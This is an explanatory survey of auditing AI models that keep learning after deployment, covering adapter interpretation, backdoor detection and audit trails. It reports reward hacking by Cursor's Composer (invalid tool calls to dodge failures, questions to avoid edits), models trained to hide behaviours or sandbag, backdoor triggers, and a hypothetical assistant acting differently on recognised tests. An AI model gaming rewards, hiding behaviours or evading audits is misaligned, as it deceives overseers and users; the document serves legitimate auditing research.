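*Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) proposes a personal model that would keep training on one user's data, imitate the user's values and preferences, and help protect the user from manipulation. An outsider auditing such a model would need access to much of the user's private life.

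### Forgetting

Training on new material can damage a model's existing knowledge, as happened when Eyuboglu and colleagues stored a document in a larger adapter. Biderman said that training on a customer's data "without destroying the model" is "pretty hard".

The results for test-time training are more reassuring but cover much shorter periods. Ouyang and colleagues found that overall scores on four tests of common sense and general knowledge stayed about the same, but their method restores the original weights after every answer, so damage can't build up. Tandon and colleagues added the unchanging MLPs to guard against forgetting, and their models also return to the starting weights. Neither study shows what would happen to an assistant that kept its updates for a year. According to Transformer's article, even well-meaning users would probably make a model forget its original training after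 enough updates.

Outdated facts are a related difficulty. Biderman pointed out that national capitals rarely change, but many facts inside a company change all the time and are hard to keep current in the weights. If a hotel moves its check-in time from two o'clock to three, a model using an adapter trained on the old document may still output two o'clock.

### Drift

TTT-E2E trains on its own output, taking a step after every 1,000 tokens it writes, so it could in principle reinforce its own mistakes. The researchers gave it 8,000 tokens from a book and let it write 8,000 more. A separate model, Qwen3-8B, scored the continuation as more predictable than one written with full attention. The researchers also read about 20 samples and thought they looked reasonable. The test was limited, since it included at most eight steps on the model's own text. Predictable text can also be dull or repetitive,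 so the score doesn't rule out every kind of decline in quality.

The rewards Cursor used to train Composer caused larger changes in behaviour. Composer has to call tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first left tasks with invalid tool calls out of the training data. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this kept the failures from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

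In another case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. In any single transcript, the question would have looked sensible. Cursor could see the problem only by tracking the rate of edits across many conversations over time.

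Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code complain when they don't get it. That should hold for faults that users notice and dislike. Users would be less help in catching changes they enjoy, such as more flattering answers, because their approval would count as success in training.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats drift, like deployment and updating, as a regular stage in the life of a model that learns during use. Cursor limits the risk of drift by testing every version before release, but tests can detect only the changes they measure.

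### Weakened refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but later training can unintentionally undo some of this. Feng and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning on harmless instructions can weaken a model's safety training. A company that continually trains a model on its customers' everyday documents could therefore make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even if none of the documents are harmful.

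Deliberate misuse adds to this risk. Feng and colleagues ran sessions with identical user messages on four open models. On average, the models complied with harmful requests 13 percentage points more often with weight updates switched on than with fixed weights.

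## Reading back what a weight change contains

Suppose an auditor has the travel company's adapter and the base model, but not the instruction trained into the adapter. The matrices B and A give the exact change to every weight, and the auditor can run the model with and without the adapter. Whether this reveals the instruction depends mostly on how the company trained the adapter. Researchers have recovered over 90% of a document's instructions from adapters trained to recite it, but only 1% to 2% from adapters trained on answers alone.

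### Scoring a recovered document

Both figures come from *From LoRA to Language*, in which researchers at the Indian company QpiAI tried to recover skill files, the written procedures that AI agents follow. They used three kinds of adapter for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B:

- Hypernetwork adapters, which the LatentSkill hypernetwork generated from the files.
- Recitation adapters, trained to print a file word for word.
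- Behavioural adapters, made by context distillation, which trained them on answers to requests but never on the file itself.

The researchers finalized a checklist of each file's key instructions before testing any method. A judge model then marked each instruction as fully stated in the recovered document (1 point), partly stated (half a point), or missing or contradicted (0). The average is the coverage score. For example, a travel skill might require distances in kilometres, prices in euros, trains before planes, and no hotels with bad reviews. If the recovered document fully states the first two, reduces the third to "mention trains", and omits the fourth, it scores 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%.

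A method can score high without reading the adapter, because anyone could guess that a travel assistant in Europe should quote prices in euros. The researchers therefore repeated each test with another skill's adapter, where a method that really reads the adapter should score close to zero. They also compared each method with retrieval, which uses the weights to find the most similar file in a collection and submits that file unchanged.

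The scores depend on which model judges them. A second judge model agreed with the first on only 272 of 485 verdicts and scored every method 7 to 21 points higher, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the percentages.

### Three ways to read an adapter

One approach uses an encoder to turn the adapter's 21.8 million numbers into a few vectors, which a writer model receives in place of part of its prompt. The researchers trained the two together to produce the skill file, but the writer learned to ignore the vectors. Supplying the correct adapter instead of a wrong one gave it about one bit of information per 1,000 tokens, which only doubles the probability of a correct 1,000-token passage. Identifying one file among the 11,000 used in training would take 13.4 bits. When the researchers trained on just eight files, the same writer used the adapter fully, so the vectors could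 carry the information. The difficulty was learning a rule that works for thousands of adapters.

Adapters for different skills are also very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 between pairs. After the researchers subtracted the average adapter, only 11.6% of the total sum of squared entries remained, and the remainders were unrelated to each other.

The second approach looks up which words the remainder points to. The model's output matrix normally turns its final activations into a score for every token. The researchers applied it to the directions in which the adapter pushes the activations. On average, 73% of an adapter's top 40 words appeared in its own file, compared with 11% in other test files. A small network trained to match adapters with files picked the correct file from 237 candidates for all 37 test adapters. An auditor could use this network to check whether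 an adapter matches the file its seller claims, but the network can't identify a file that isn't among the candidates.

The researchers gave a writer model the top words and 30 similar lines from other files and had it write a new document. This reached 22.3% coverage, lower than retrieval's.

In the third approach, the researchers ran the adapter by attaching it to the base model. They then added a second small adapter and trained only that one, so that the combined model wrote out the skill file when asked. An adapter affects the output only through BAx, its product with the model's activations. Running the model computes these products directly, so the second adapter doesn't have to learn what they would do, as a reader of the raw numbers must.

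| Method | Coverage | Coverage with a wrong adapter | Statements the original doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a similar file | 26.9% | Not reported | 66% |
| Weights as data, plus words and lines | 22.7% | 22.5% | 55% |
| Words and lines only | 22.3% | 1.6% | 54% |
| Running the adapted model | 38.7% | 1.5% | 39% |
| Running the adapted model, plus words and lines | 43.7% | 1.3% | 39% |

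In both the second and last rows, the writer had the correct words and lines but the wrong adapter. Its score hardly changed in the second row, but in the last row it followed the wrong adapter and scored almost nothing. Retrieval did well partly because seven of the test files had near-copies in the collection. Without those seven files, its score fell to 15.3%, while the methods that run the model stayed at 37% to 40%.

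These documents would still be hard to use in an audit, because more than a third of their statements have no basis in the original and nothing marks which ones those are. In one case, the recovered document contained the real steps in different words, along with a made-up second set of requirements, and was almost twice as long as the original.

Recitation adapters gave much better results. The researchers made them for 41 skill files from a public benchmark. At rank 64, the same writers recovered 90% to 93% of the instructions. Putting a recovered file in the base model's prompt produced 85% to 91% of the original file's improvement. A company that releases such an adapter may therefore reveal its procedure.

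### Adapters trained only on answers

The researchers also made behavioural adapters from the same 41 files, using about 240 requests for each. The writers recovered 1% to 2% of the instructions from these adapters. They scored 8% when given another skill's adapter, probably because the files share some standard passages.

The adapters had still learned the skills. They produced 47% to 58% of the original file's improvement when attached to the model with no file in the prompt, while the documents written from them produced no improvement.

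The writers had been trained only on adapters that stored their file's text, so the researchers trained another writer on 45 behavioural adapters. It reached 7.3% on eight new ones, compared with 1.2% when given a wrong adapter, but it had mostly memorised its training files. It tended to name the right subject but miss the details. For a skill about drawing architecture diagrams, for example, it wrote "AI Assistant for Code Review and Documentation". On adapters made the same way as the 41 above, it reached only 1.1%. Training on more adapters might help, but 45 are too few to tell.

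The travel company used context distillation, so its adapter is of this kind. Some of the original wording may be impossible to recover by any method. If every sample question was about distances, "give all distances in kilometres" and "use metric units" would have produced the same training answers and therefore the same adapter. An auditor could at best find out what the adapter does.

### An agent that compares two models

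For behavioural adapters, the QpiAI researchers tried a method that needs no training. An agent based on Claude ran the base model and the adapted model on the same tasks, looked for the first step where they differed, and wrote a skill file of up to 800 words from what it found.

The main test was ALFWorld, the text game about household chores. Qwen2.5-7B won 25% of the test games on its own and 81% with an adapter trained on expert play. With the agent's file in its prompt and no adapter, it won 58%, a little over half of the adapter's benefit. This rose to 65% with a stronger agent that could revise its file over five rounds and saw each time how many practice games the model won.

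But the agent may have learned little from the adapter. Given an adapter for an unrelated task, it wrote files that won 52% of games. The stronger agent won 67% with no adapter, slightly more than with one. A capable agent can work out most of how to put a clean mug on a shelf without an adapter.

Examining the right adapter helped when its behaviour was arbitrary. One adapter converted commands for Docker, a tool for running software, into configuration files that followed conventions nobody could guess, such as a fixed project name. The base model got 21% of conversions exactly right when given a file the agent had written after examining this adapter, and none when the agent had examined the wrong one. On a task of sorting support tickets by an invented rule, the scores were 87% with the right adapter and 65% with the wrong one.

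The researchers also hid a rule in each of two ALFWorld adapters. One rule made the model type "inventory" just before its winning move, and the other made it type "look" after first picking something up. The agent stated the correct rule in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated the other adapter's rule. In four sessions without a second model to compare, it found neither rule.

An auditor should therefore trust a strange finding more than a plausible one. If the agent reports that the travel adapter makes answers polite and well organised, it could have written the same about almost any assistant. A report that the adapter makes the model give distances in kilometres would be better evidence, but the agent will miss this change unless it asks about the right distances. Both models might give the distance from Lyon to Geneva in kilometres, but they would probably use different units for the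 distance from Boston to New York.

### Training models to describe their own changes

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what its fine-tuning changed. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), trains the adapter on triplets of a fine-tuned model Mᵢ, a question qᵢ and the correct answer yᵢ. The researchers know the answer because they chose it before training Mᵢ.

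They attach the same adapter A to every model and adjust only A, to minimise

(1/n) Σ −log P(yᵢ | qᵢ, Mᵢ with A attached)

The loss is low when every model gives its own correct answer. Because A and the question are the same for all models, A can lower the loss only by using the differences between them. If this works for enough models, it may also work for a model whose answer nobody knows.

In Goel and colleagues' main test, each model was trained to bring up a particular topic, but only after a trigger. One model brought up basketball only if the user's message began with "Your SEP code is 432". They trained the DIT adapter on 4,660 such models and asked 100 others "What topic were you trained on?", without the trigger. A judge scored how close the answers were to the truth, from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. When another model guessed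 the topic from Qwen3-4B's answers to 20 ordinary questions, the average was 1.38. DIT did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger that was not in its training data.

In a second test, each model had learned to write news stories about one event, and a new adapter was trained to give the event's headline. This adapter scored 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma 3 4B. But the topic and headline adapters each scored close to 1 when tested on the other's task, so an auditor would need to know roughly what kind of change to expect before choosing an adapter.

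DIT also failed to find triggers. When the researchers retrained it to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right on any of five models, no better than guessing. They suggest that a model may be able to recognise a trigger but not produce it, just as a website can check a password while storing only a scrambled version. An auditor might therefore learn that the travel assistant has a hidden habit but not what triggers it.

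Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make the method more general by training on eight kinds of behaviour, including harmful role-play and deliberate poor performance. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. The models had also been trained not to admit these behaviours. An investigating agent that could use the introspection adapter included the right behaviour among its ten predictions 59% of the time. The next-best tool reached 53%, and activation oracles reached 44%.

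False alarms are the main weakness. On models with no special training, the adapter often reports behaviours from its own training examples. For 15.8% of AuditBench models, it wrongly reported deliberate underperformance. On two models that did deliberately underperform, it reported this in 33% of answers but couldn't identify when they did it. A single report of deliberate underperformance would therefore be weak evidence.

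### Language models that read weights

In *LoRAcles*, De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues (2026) trained language models to take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. Unlike DIT, a LoRAcle never runs the adapted model. A similar approach passed on only one bit in the QpiAI study, but De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained on up to 100,000 adapters instead of about 11,000, and asked for short answers instead of whole documents.

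*LoRAcles* produces its many adapters by training each one on a small set of ordinary documents, and pairs each one with questions about those documents. For example, one adapter was trained on advice about managing asthma and paired with the question "Briefly: what was the given model trained to know or do?"

The raw matrices B and A are a poor input, because doubling B and halving A leaves the adapter's effect unchanged. *LoRAcle*, a model card for a version based on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, describes a program that avoids this problem by calculating the product BA and breaking it into a sum of rank-1 matrices, ordered by size. The program keeps the directions of the 16 largest matrices for each part of each layer, 5,376 vectors in all, and adds them to the reading model's activations near the bottom of the network.

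On 181 new adapters, this version's average loss on the correct answers was 1.80 with the right vectors, 2.49 with random ones, and 2.68 with another adapter's. The model was clearly using the vectors, since another adapter's gave a higher loss than random ones. It usually got the subject right but sometimes attached a fact to the wrong name.

According to De Schamphelaere and colleagues, LoRAcles outperform earlier tools on AuditBench. But the scores depend heavily on the number of attempts. For one version, ceselder reports in *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)* that at least one of six answers was right for 48.2% of models, while only 13.1% of individual answers were right. An auditor with six answers wouldn't know which, if any, was right. According to the same page, judging answers against loosely worded descriptions makes the scores 1.3 to 2.5 times higher.

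LoRAcles are also the first tool to have some success at describing triggers defined by meaning, such as a conversation topic, rather than by an exact code. De Schamphelaere and colleagues say that LoRAcles still hallucinate and describe only the most prominent changes, which limits their use on models trained for more than one narrow purpose.

### Directions that stand out

The largest rank-1 parts of a weight change can also help an auditor monitor a model in use. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, calculate the difference ΔW between a fine-tuned matrix and the original, then use singular value decomposition to write it as

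ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-1 matrix, and the terms are ordered by size σ, largest first. The vector u₁ is the direction in which fine-tuning changed the matrix's output most. WeightWatch tracks 40 such directions in each layer. It records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between each direction and the activations on ordinary text, then flags any input whose similarity falls outside that range.

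The tests used models that answer harmful requests only when the prompt contains a trigger. In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in the ordinary text too. The method widens the range after every alarm, so it could miss the same trigger the second time.

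Many false alarms are likely at first. If inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the latest of n inputs sets a new high or low in one direction is at most 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this upper bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The actual rate reaches 1% sooner if one input tends to set records in several directions at once.

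An auditor can also look for the texts that score highest and lowest in each direction. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with a million conversations and three widely used open models. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions concerned emojis, compared with one or two in each of the other models. When tested on suitable prompts, Qwen used emojis in half of its answers, more than either of the others. But this method can't find a behaviour that never occurs in the conversations. Political content made up 2% to 4% of the fine-tuning data for one of the models, OLMo, but no direction reflected it.

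The training method also affects whether a weight change reveals a hidden behaviour. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* kept only the largest rank-1 part of each weight change in AuditBench models. This uncovered the hidden behaviour in 85% to 98% of cases when the model had learned it from documents, but in only 18% to 38% when the model had learned it from sample conversations.

The change in a model's activations can reveal more than the change in its weights. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations strongly enough to reveal that subject. The QpiAI researchers found an example in the ALFWorld adapter with the "inventory" rule. They averaged the differences between adapted and base activations over 200 points in the game, removed what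 three similar adapters had in common, and applied the output matrix. The word "inventory" ranked first for this adapter and 447th and 5,113th for the other two, although the researchers chose the layer after seeing the results. The same calculation on the weights alone ranked the rule words first even for an adapter without the rule.

Such traces may be much fainter in a commercial model trained on many subjects. Shenoy and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into some of their training data so that their adapter couldn't rely on such superficial traces.

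### Finding backdoors in weights

Checking whether an adapter contains a backdoor is easier than recovering its text. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) calculates 20 numbers for each adapter, five for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. One is the largest singular value's share of the total, meaning that value divided by the sum of all the singular values. Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a share of 0.8, while 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4. A simple link between a trigger and a fixed reply tends to concentrate the weight change in one direction, which raises the share.

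They trained a classifier on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new ones of each type. It classified all of them correctly for each of three base models. This evidence is limited because the new backdoors used the same two triggers as the training set, "cf" and "Important update:". The true false alarm rate could also be as high as 6%, even though there were no false alarms among the 50 harmless adapters. At that rate, someone screening 3,000 public adapters might have to investigate 180 harmless ones.

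Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to find the trigger itself without running the suspect model:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's in the early layers.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, calculate how strongly this difference acts on the activations that the base model produces for that token.
3. Do the same for about five harmless fine-tuned versions of the same base model.
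4. Rank the tokens by how far the suspect's score is above the harmless average, in standard deviations.

Suppose "the" scores 10 in the suspect model, while the harmless models average 9.5 with a standard deviation of 1, so "the" is half a standard deviation above average. If "ledger" scores 4 against an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it is six standard deviations above average and ranks higher. The method recovers nothing without the harmless models, because all fine-tuning of a given base model tends to affect the same tokens.

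For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It raised no false alarms in six cases without a backdoor, but six are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 39%. An attacker who knows the method can train a backdoor that it misses.

The method also doesn't find the backdoor's mechanism. When Khilar restored every weight that the method reads to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. An operator could therefore use the result to search for the trigger but not to remove the backdoor.

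Neither study used a model with more than a few billion parameters. Khilar cites research in which a similar detector perfectly separated backdoored adapters from harmless ones at 1.5 billion parameters but did only slightly better than chance at 7 billion.

### When many contexts share one set of weights

These methods have different requirements:

| Method | Must the auditor run the changed model? | What else the auditor needs |
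|---|---|---|
| Writing out the skill file | Yes | The base model, and thousands of adapters with known files |
| Agent that compares two models | Yes | The base model and suitable tasks, but not the weights themselves |
| DIT and introspection adapters | Yes | Hundreds or thousands of models with known changes to the same base model |
| LoRAcles | No | The base model and tens of thousands of adapters with known contents |
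| WeightWatch | Yes | The base model and a large sample of ordinary text |
| Backdoor classifier | No | Hundreds of harmless and backdoored adapters |
| Khilar's method | No | The base model and about five harmless fine-tuned versions |

Zhong and Raghunathan's method is unreliable without the base model. When they applied it to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. A company such as Cursor has both the base model and the current weights, but its customers have neither.

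Even the company can't isolate what one context contributed after merging many into the same weights. Suppose one customer's documents add a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) to the weights, and another's add one with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). The total change has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). But a matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) plus one with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) gives the same total. Subtracting the base model's weights recovers this total but not which pair produced it. Singular value decomposition would give one possible pair, but it chooses directions at right angles to each other, and there is no reason to expect that of the changes real documents produce.

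Tests on models with several changes suggest that an auditor would miss many of them. Shenoy and colleagues applied their introspection adapter to a model trained to exploit 52 biases in an automated grader. The resulting answers described 16 of the biases, but never the underlying goal of getting a high score. The researchers also found that when a behaviour was already present in the model used as the base, the share of answers describing it fell from 22% to 8% for one behaviour and from 26% to 10% for another.

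A company can save a copy of the weights before each update and compare consecutive copies to see the effect of that update alone, rather than of everything since the original training. This would work well for a team whose model took in a few documents overnight, but at Cursor even one five-hour cycle combines the reactions of a great many users.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that doesn't require an earlier copy of the model. The researchers train a small part of the model, usually 3% to 25% of the adjustable parameters, on open examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form learns to show it openly with less training. For comparison, they train the same model on behaviours it isn't thought to have.

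One of their models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes pretends to have run code, but only in response to unusual prompts. When they trained just 5% of the parameters on examples of this, the behaviour reached 64% of the level it reached when they trained all the parameters. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. They haven't yet compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

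To test the travel assistant, an auditor could train it briefly on answers in kilometres and, separately, on answers in nautical miles. If it learned to use kilometres much faster, that would suggest a hidden preference for them. But it could also learn them faster because kilometres are far more common in ordinary text, so the auditor would want to repeat the test on a similar model without the instruction. The auditor would also need to suspect a preference for kilometres before running the test.

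## Auditing a deployed model that carries unseen context

Auditors can recover little from a model's weights, so an investigation usually depends on what the operator saved beforehand. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a case in which a bank's assistant answers questions about mortgages. Months after its launch, a customer follows its advice and then learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended mortgage is unsuitable for the customer's income. The bank has to find out which version of the model gave the advice, which prompt and settings it used, and who approved them. In many companies, this information is scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails.

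Suppose the customer is a first-time buyer with an irregular income, and the assistant recommended a variable-rate mortgage, whose payments rise with interest rates. Nothing in the chat explains the recommendation. The cause is an old sales memo that told staff to offer variable rates to first-time buyers. Whether an investigator can identify this cause depends on where the system stored the memo's influence.

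### Frozen weights and full text

In the easiest case, the weights are frozen, and the application retrieved the memo from the bank's files and put it in the context. The chat window doesn't show the memo, so the investigator needs the full context, including the system prompt, retrieved files and saved memories. They also need the exact model version and the sampling settings, plus the random seed if they want to reproduce the wording.

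The bank may not have all of the text. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) points out that a model's provider, the application's developer and the user can each add instructions without seeing everything the others have added. The investigator may therefore have to ask the provider for its hidden system message.

Auditors can replay the logged text to check that the record is right, but rounding differences make this harder on ordinary servers. *Vosti* (2026) calls a system deterministic if the same model, configuration, prompt and sampler state always give bit-for-bit identical scores for the possible tokens. The paper describes a server that meets this definition, with an automated prover checking selected parts of the calculation. The server runs about as fast as ordinary ones when most of the work is generating answers rather than reading prompts.

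The bank can also check whether the provider ran the model it promised. With a shared random seed and 300 tokens of output, the method by Karvonen and colleagues can almost perfectly detect whether the provider substituted a version compressed to four bits per weight.

A replay doesn't show which part of the text caused the recommendation. To test the memo, the investigator runs the question many times with it and many times without it. If the assistant recommends the variable rate in 80 of 100 runs with the memo and 15 of 100 without it, the memo is very likely responsible. Weaker influences take more runs to detect. For a difference between 20% and 15% to be twice its standard error, the investigator would need about 460 runs of each version.

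Such tests are necessary because a prompt's wording is a poor guide to its effect. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and similar instructions and found contradictory claims about what they can achieve. Some studies report that stating values explicitly in a prompt reduces unsafe outputs. Others found that some models remained unsafe for some uses despite explicit safety instructions, or followed general values such as helpfulness more reliably than user-defined values. Automatically generated prompts can also be hard for people to interpret.

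Governments have nevertheless started to treat system prompts as something they can inspect. Neumann and colleagues discuss a US executive order on "woke AI" in federal agencies and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and warn that this approach can create a "false sense of control". An instruction in the bank's system prompt to "always put the customer's interests first" would be evidence of what the bank intended, but only testing can show whether the assistant followed it.

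### Compressed state

Suppose the bank instead compressed the memo and other policy documents into a cartridge, the small trained cache described earlier, and stopped putting the documents in the context. The investigator needs the cartridge file and the model version it was made for to rerun the conversation with and without the cartridge. If the recommendation appears only with the cartridge, something in it is responsible, but nobody can remove just the memo from it, as they could if the documents were in the context as text.

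If the bank kept the documents, it can train new cartridges with and without the memo. It should train several of each, because every training run gives slightly different results. If the bank deleted the documents, the investigator can trace the advice only as far as the cartridge. If the bank uses a commercial provider's encrypted item, it also depends on the provider to keep accepting that item.

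### An attached adapter

The bank may instead have trained the memo into an adapter. The investigator then needs the adapter file, its strength setting and a record showing that it was attached during the conversation. The most useful test is to rerun the question without the adapter. If the recommendation disappears, the adapter caused it.

That doesn't prove that the memo caused the behavior. Adapters can have side effects unrelated to their source text, as some Doc-to-LoRA adapters did. To test the memo's effect, the bank has to train another adapter without the memo, which requires the original documents. If those are missing, the investigator would have to read the adapter directly, which recovers almost nothing if the adapter was trained on answers alone.

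Removal tests can also mislead if several adapters are active. If two of them each make the model favour variable rates, removing only one may change nothing. Ten adapters have 1,024 possible combinations, so the investigator could start by removing all ten and then attaching each one alone. This would identify both adapters in the example but miss an effect that appears only when two adapters are attached together.

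### Continually updated weights

The hardest case is an assistant that keeps learning from the bank's documents and its customers' reactions, because the weights that produced the advice may no longer exist. Without a saved copy, nobody can replay the conversation, and asking the current model the same question shows only how it answers now.

With saved copies of the model, the investigator can search for the update that introduced the recommendation. If the bank updates its model every five hours, as Cursor did with its coding model, it produces about 1,750 versions a year. The investigator tests the middle version, discards the half that can't contain the change, and repeats. Eleven rounds are enough if the recommendation appeared in one version and stayed in all later ones. The search can't identify a single responsible update if the tendency grew a little with each one.

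One update may also combine the memo with thousands of customer ratings, so the bank would have to repeat the update without the memo to separate their effects. Even without a memo, the model could learn to recommend mortgages with low initial payments if customers gave high ratings to answers that mentioned such payments. No document would then state the cause, and the investigator could find it only by looking for a pattern in the ratings.

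| Set-up | What the investigator must obtain | What they can replay | Where the trail can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights, full text | The whole context, model version, sampling settings and seed | The conversation, with or without any passage | At a passage whose effect is too small to measure |
| Compressed state | The state file, model version and original documents | The conversation, with or without the whole state | At the state, if the documents are gone |
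| Attached adapter | The adapter, its strength, the base model and original documents | The conversation, with or without the adapter | At the adapter, if the documents are gone |
| Continually updated weights | The version that answered, earlier checkpoints, and the data and settings for each update | The conversation, on any saved version | At an update that mixed many people's data, or at gradual drift |

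### Records to keep

The bank could avoid most of these dead ends by keeping:

- the source text of every adapter or compressed state, with any sample questions used to train it;
- an identifier for each adapter and weight version, logged with every response, along with the adapter's strength;
- the data, settings and order of all updates;
- checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights;
- the results of tests with each adapter removed, rerun whenever the adapter or the base model changes.

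The order of the updates matters because each one starts from the result of the last. Suppose a weight starts at 0, one update moves it halfway to 10, and another moves it halfway to 0. In that order, the weight goes to 5 and then to 2.5. In the reverse order, it stays at 0 and then goes to 5.

Ojewale and colleagues designed a log that covers much of this list. Software adds an entry when someone trains a model, changes a prompt template or releases a version, and managers add entries for approvals and exceptions. Each entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone later edits entry 50, its hash no longer matches its contents, and recalculating that hash breaks the link to entry 51. They also wrote a small open-source version that works with common training software.

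Hashes can't reveal an event that nobody logged. Someone who controls the whole log could also edit an entry and recalculate every later hash undetected, unless an outsider holds a copy of the originals. For this reason, Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures and external timestamps. Their standard entry has fields for the model, dataset and deployment but none for an adapter, so the bank would have to add the adapter's identifier and strength to the free-form details.

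To protect privacy, the log can store hashes and redacted summaries of conversations and point to fuller records with restricted access. But a hash can only confirm that a document is the one the bank used, so if the bank keeps the memo's hash and deletes the memo, an investigator will know that a document went into the adapter but not what it contained.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tested whether updates to the weights can be reconstructed exactly from a good enough record. For each small batch of training data, the system recorded the order of the examples, the random seed and the learning rate. It also saved a starting checkpoint and kept the software and hardware the same. Repeating the training of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from this record reproduced every number exactly. The record took up 4.1 MB, compared with 11.1 GB for one checkpoint.

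The same record can show what the weights would have been without certain examples. The system returns to a checkpoint from before the first of them and repeats the training with blanks in their place. The resulting weights exactly matched those from a separate run of the same procedure. But when Abdullah X regrouped the remaining examples to close the gaps, the weights were different. There is therefore more than one "model without the memo", and an investigator should check that the recommendation disappears in each.

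This works only if the operator starts recording before training begins. Abdullah X also used a single processor for each run. Companies train large models on many processors at once, which makes it harder to repeat calculations in exactly the same order.

### Costs and deletion

Source texts and adapters take up little space, but full checkpoints are large. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 140 GB, so saving all 1,750 versions from a year would take about 245 TB. Saving one a day would reduce this to about 51 TB, and the bank could reconstruct the versions in between if its training is exactly repeatable.

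Removing examples can take nearly as long as the original training. If m examples are scattered at random through the data, the system has to repeat the training from the earliest one onward, which is about m/(m + 1) of the training on average. That is half for one example and 95% for 20. When Abdullah X removed a random 5% of the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training data, repeating the training took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original.

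Privacy law can limit how long a company keeps records that would help an investigator, because they often contain personal data. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent a company relied on. The right has exceptions, including one for data a company needs for legal claims, so the bank could probably keep the records of a disputed conversation. It would have a much weaker justification for keeping everyone's conversations indefinitely in case a dispute arises later.

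Text memories are the easiest to handle. Loomba and Leong note that the usual duties of access, correction and deletion apply to them. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, and California's privacy law covers inferences used to profile people. If the assistant saves a note that a customer is "comfortable with risk", the note may be personal data even though the customer never said so.

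It is less clear whether weights count as personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Authorities must judge each case, and a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it or identifying people is insignificant. An adapter made to answer questions about one customer's file would probably fail that test, while one trained on thousands of answers about mortgage products might pass.

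Deleting a text while keeping the adapter made from it is the worst combination, because the person's data may still influence answers and nobody can explain how. Deleting the adapter as well solves the privacy problem, but investigators can no longer replay conversations that used it. The bank can give each customer a separate adapter so that one deletion request doesn't affect anyone else's records. If it has merged everyone's data into the same weights, older checkpoints may still contain what the customer wanted erased.

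Abdullah X points out that the identifiers in a list of training examples stay in the record after the examples are gone, and may themselves reveal who someone is. Replacing them with coded pseudonyms reduces this risk.

### Evaluations that expire

Safety evaluations done before release also go out of date when a model learns during use, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued in January 2026. Evaluators such as government safety institutes test a fixed model, and their report is useful because users then get the same model. If the model keeps learning after release, the report soon stops being an accurate description of the model in use.

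The Initiative imagines a coding assistant that changes over six months without being attacked. Legitimate discussions among security researchers teach it how to exploit software flaws. It also learns that users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so it refuses less often. It may also learn to recognise the formal style of test questions and behave more cautiously when it meets them. These scenarios are hypothetical, although misuse experiments by Feng and colleagues found that updates can weaken refusals.

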